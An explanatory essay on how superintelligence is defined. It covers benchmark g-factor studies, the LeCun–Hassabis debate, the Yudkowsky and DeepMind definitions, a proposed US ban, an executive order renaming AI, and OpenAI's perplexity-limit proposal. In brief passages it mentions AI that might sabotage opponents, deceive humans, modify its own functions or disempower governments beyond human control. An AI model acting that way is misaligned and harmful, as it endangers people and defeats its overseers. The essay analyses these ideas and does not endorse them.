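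*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that if intelligence is a mixture of separate abilities, there is no single variable to put into Bostrom's equation. If it is instead a single quantity like IQ, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at designing AI. A commenter replied that a machine could improve several variables at once. It could, but anyone arguing for rapid growth would then have to explain why the variables improve together.

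In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a more precise solution that replaces general intelligence with particular capacities. If a system with more of one capacity, such as skill at designing AI systems, is proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it, that capacity could grow rapidly from one generation of machines to the next. So could any other capacity that tends to rise with it. The argument still requires a way to measure the first capacity, but not a scale for intelligence as a whole. It also requires evidence that the abilities we care about, such as science or persuasion, rise along with skill at AI design.

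### How far abilities rise together

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, and that versions of *g* from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. Psychologists disagree about what causes it. Some think *g* is a real capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think it appears because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or because abilities help one another to develop.

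Researchers have done similar analyses of AI systems, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer analysed 19 models and cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses the data behind Epoch's index.

| Analysis | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
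|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | The same | 77% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on which models and benchmarks each analysis includes. They can also be misleadingly high. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations. Krakauer adjusted for release date to try to remove this effect and still found a large common factor. He also found that the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models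 from September 2024 onward, too small a group for the decline to be more than suggestive. Not every study finds a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest. Models that score high on this factor tend to be good at tasks that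 require a series of actions, and bad at vision and advanced maths. That pattern looks like the result of what one company chose to work on.

The difference matters for Chalmers's argument. In a deep world, a machine that improved its ability to design AI would probably improve at most other things too. In a contingent world, it might have to work on each ability separately, and improvement in one would be weaker evidence of improvement in the others.

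None of these analyses puts humans and machines on a common scale. A factor that summarizes differences among people may not summarize differences between people and machines. Lewis expects that giving IQ tests to AI models, or AI benchmarks to people, would produce a much weaker common factor. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does place humans and AI models on one axis, but calls this "arguably quite objectionable" because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. The evidence therefore supports a rough ranking of AI models against each other better than it supports comparing them with humans, as Bostrom's definition does.

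### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether even humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and seems general to us only because "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine", as quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025). For example, he said we are terrible at chess because we lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

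Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025). He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that the human brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it impressive that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

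LeCun and three colleagues replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a universal computer, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply, because a person with endless scrap paper could in principle do any computation a fast computer can, but too slowly to be a practical rival. But it does not count against superintelligence, since a machine has less to surpass if humans are narrow specialists.

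A more serious challenge is that breadth might limit depth. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. They argue that a specialized system will usually beat a general one at its own task. Kelly likewise says that a mind built to do everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. Both claims may be true, but Bostrom's definition requires a machine to beat humans, not every specialized machine. A superintelligence could lose to a dedicated chess program and still play far better than any person.

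The trade-off would rule out superintelligence only if humans were already close to the best possible balance of abilities. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, gives reasons to doubt that they are. Unlike machines, which have other limits, human brains have to run on little energy, shed their heat and fit through the birth canal. Evolution also shaped them for survival and reproduction more than for science or engineering.

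## Where later definitions and laws draw the line

Applying Bostrom's definition requires deciding which humans a system must beat, by how much, and in which domains. Later writers have made these choices for different purposes. In *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky wanted precise language for discussing advanced machines. Genewein and colleagues needed a working definition for their 2026 Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from US Congress members Sanders and Casar in September 2026, defines superintelligence in order to outlaw it. The same month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

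| | Which humans | By what margin | In which domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | "humans" | "greatly exceeds" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Yudkowsky | All humans | "a significant margin", unless nobody could do better | All cognitive domains |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and the technology of 2010 | Better results, about ten times as fast | Virtually all domains of human activity |
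| Sanders and Casar, performance test | "human" | "match or exceed" | "a broad range" |
| Sanders and Casar, disempowerment test | None | None | Whatever it takes to disempower humanity |
| Executive order | None | None | None |

### Yudkowsky's ceiling

Yudkowsky grades performance within a domain on five levels. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats everyone most of the time, a strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs as well as anything possibly could. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

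The "optimal" level solves a problem with games like tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw, so no machine can greatly exceed a competent child. Under Bostrom's wording, tic-tac-toe has to be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" permits. Yudkowsky needs no exceptions, because a machine that plays perfectly meets his standard even though it can't beat a careful opponent. He adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real-world game might sabotage the other player. The limit on performance therefore depends on whether the domain includes only moves on the board or also what the players can do to each other.

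"A significant margin" is no more exact than "greatly", but Yudkowsky adds two conditions that need no unit of measurement. Under one of them, a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low. If hydrogen's lightness is a reason to expect an underestimate, the machine will already have taken that into account.

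The other condition concerns plans. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence with the goal U would follow plan π₀, and a human then thinks of a plan π₁ that gives U a higher expected value (E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀]). The prediction is then probably wrong, because the machine should have found π₁ or something better. This condition makes sense only for a machine that has goals, which Bostrom's definition does not require.

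### Why DeepMind chose 2010

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence relative to human performance, so the standard rises as better computers and textbooks let people do more, even if the machine stays the same. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 so that the baseline does not move. A superintelligence has to reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated knowledge of that year. The group is about the size of a whole specialized research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues say that these resources would not be enough for the group to build a superintelligence first and use it on the problem.

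The machine also has to be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A group of 30,000 experts does 300,000 person-years of work in ten years, and the machine would have to produce something better within one. This is far more demanding than beating the best individual in each field. A collective can also qualify, because Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies.

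Nobody can run this comparison, because the group never existed. The closest evidence is what real research fields achieved in the years before 2010, but those fields were not well coordinated. The test also suits tasks like mapping a genome, which thirty thousand people can do together, better than tasks like comforting a grieving friend, which one kind person can do just as well as a large group. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by using whatever group size does best, including one, so the comparison may be with a whole research field in biology and with a single gifted person in conversation.

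They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans helping. This definition needs no fixed date or margin. They rejected it partly because it could set the bar much higher, since people who use AI to extend their abilities might keep adding something useful long after the AI could outperform any unaided group. They also thought it would wrongly suggest that people were no longer needed. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still have to direct the machine toward results that people find worthwhile.

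The second reason is an objection to the name more than to the test. The first is more substantial and also applies to Yudkowsky's condition on plans. A person who can improve on a machine's plan is still contributing something, so his condition is close to the definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected. His superintelligence might have to be considerably more capable than theirs, even though he compares his mainly with individuals and they compare theirs with an entire research field.

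### Whether the proposed ban covers AGI

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, anyone who developed or deployed a system that met the bill's definition of superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

According to the sponsors' summary, a system is a superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. One, the performance test, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Including systems that only match humans makes the ban much wider than one on AI that "exceeds" human cognition, which is how Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the target. An AGI matches humans at most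 cognitive tasks, which is surely a broad range, so the test covers every AGI.

The definition may also cover present systems. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are already superhuman in many respects. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" means a typical adult or the best person in each field. If it means a typical adult, a chatbot that does at least as well as one at mathematics, programming, translation and legal questions arguably qualifies. Far fewer systems meet the higher standard.

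The sponsors probably don't intend to outlaw existing products. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Separately from the ban, the bill would pause advanced AI until the new agency had rules for reviewing it. That pause would have little purpose if the ban already covered most advanced systems. This is a good argument for reading the performance test narrowly, but developers who relied on it would be taking a serious risk.

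The disempowerment test covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. It does not require a system to outperform anyone or to be capable across many domains. A machine that was superb at hacking, strategy and persuasion but poor at everything else could meet the test without meeting Bostrom's definition. The disempowerment test fits the bill's purpose better than the performance test does, because Yudkowsky expects many of the problems of controlling AI to appear before full superintelligence. A law that applied only to systems superior in every domain could therefore come too late.

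The disempowerment test is hard to apply before a disaster. Whether a system could disempower a government depends partly on the government's defences, so the same model might be legal one year and illegal another. "Undermining" is also vague enough to cover propaganda. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An inspector could test for some of these directly, but a ban on the ability to deceive might cover many ordinary chatbots.

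Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. He called for "a more measured approach".

### The order that renamed AI

Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 applies the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, to everything that the US Code calls artificial intelligence. The Code's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. Spam filters and chess programs both fit this definition, although Bostrom used a chess program as an example of something that is not superintelligent.

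*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". Federal agencies now have to use the term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

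The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Both were due about 28 November. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. On 6 December, Giella was still using the definition borrowed from the US Code to explain the term.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded to the order within a day by telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected on grounds closer to Bostrom's definition. He predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that had reached, or were "close to", what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". That usage would preserve both the old name for AI and a separate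 meaning for superintelligence, but "close to" would let the term cover systems that have not reached the bar.

Federal usage is inconsistent too. Giella found that a State Department page called one project the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. The confusion could get worse if Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill while the order was still in force. Some federal officials would then be promoting "Super Intelligence" while others were enforcing a ban on "artificial superintelligence".

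### Perplexity as a measure

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a numerical limit that would not require a list of domains. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

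A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigns the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always assigns the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

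Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's results, measured on internal computer code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

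He reasons that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, and that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. If so, developers could treat a falling loss as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ordinary benchmarks can't provide this warning, because each covers only the tasks its designers chose.

The warning might be short. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate.

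Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, when developers reward the model for good results and it learns to solve science problems and write code.

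Two OpenAI models show how much this omits. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give GPT-4o and o1 nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but put them at 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, a difference that arose after pretraining. Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so a measure that gives these two models nearly the same score can't determine whether either one meets it. Kaplan also warns that if developers limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover capability gained after pretraining, but where the line falls would then depend largely on those measurements.

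The companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each uses its own code as the test. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. This gap is about the same as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open problems. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text.

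Even with a common test, perplexity would only compare models with each other, not with people. Developers would know to stop at a loss of 0.70, but someone would have to establish separately which tasks a model with that loss does better than humans, and by how much.

### The strongest systems of late 2026

The best current AI systems greatly exceed humans in parts of mathematics and software. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. An OpenAI system proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can break down in finite time. AI also produced a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage. The proposed proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Other systems translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming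 language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

Mathematicians had not managed these proofs, and a programmer would need far longer than two weeks to rewrite half a million lines. Some of this work is very expensive, but Bostrom's definition mentions only performance, so cost doesn't count against a system. Speed also counts in a system's favour, and current models can read several books in seconds.

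Breadth is the main obstacle. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are "not yet general enough" to be AGI, which they define as matching the median human at most cognitive tasks. If they are right, the systems that produced these proofs still do worse than an ordinary person at too many other things, and are far from greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains. This is an overall judgment from June 2026, not a score for each domain, and OpenAI's loss figures suggest that models are improving quickly.

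Leaders of AI companies also describe superintelligence as still to come. Altman and Brockman "look ahead to superintelligence" in their essay of 30 November. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and doubted that people could control a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts consider the government's new name for AI "more aspirational than accurate".

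The White House comes closest to saying that superintelligence already exists. Trump's order describes "a new era of Super Intelligence" and refers to "nearly every other domain of human endeavor", which resembles Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest". But the order credits the technology with helping Americans achieve what was previously impossible in those domains. A tool can do that without outperforming people in each domain, so even if the White House is right about the benefits, it has not shown that today's systems meet Bostrom's definition.
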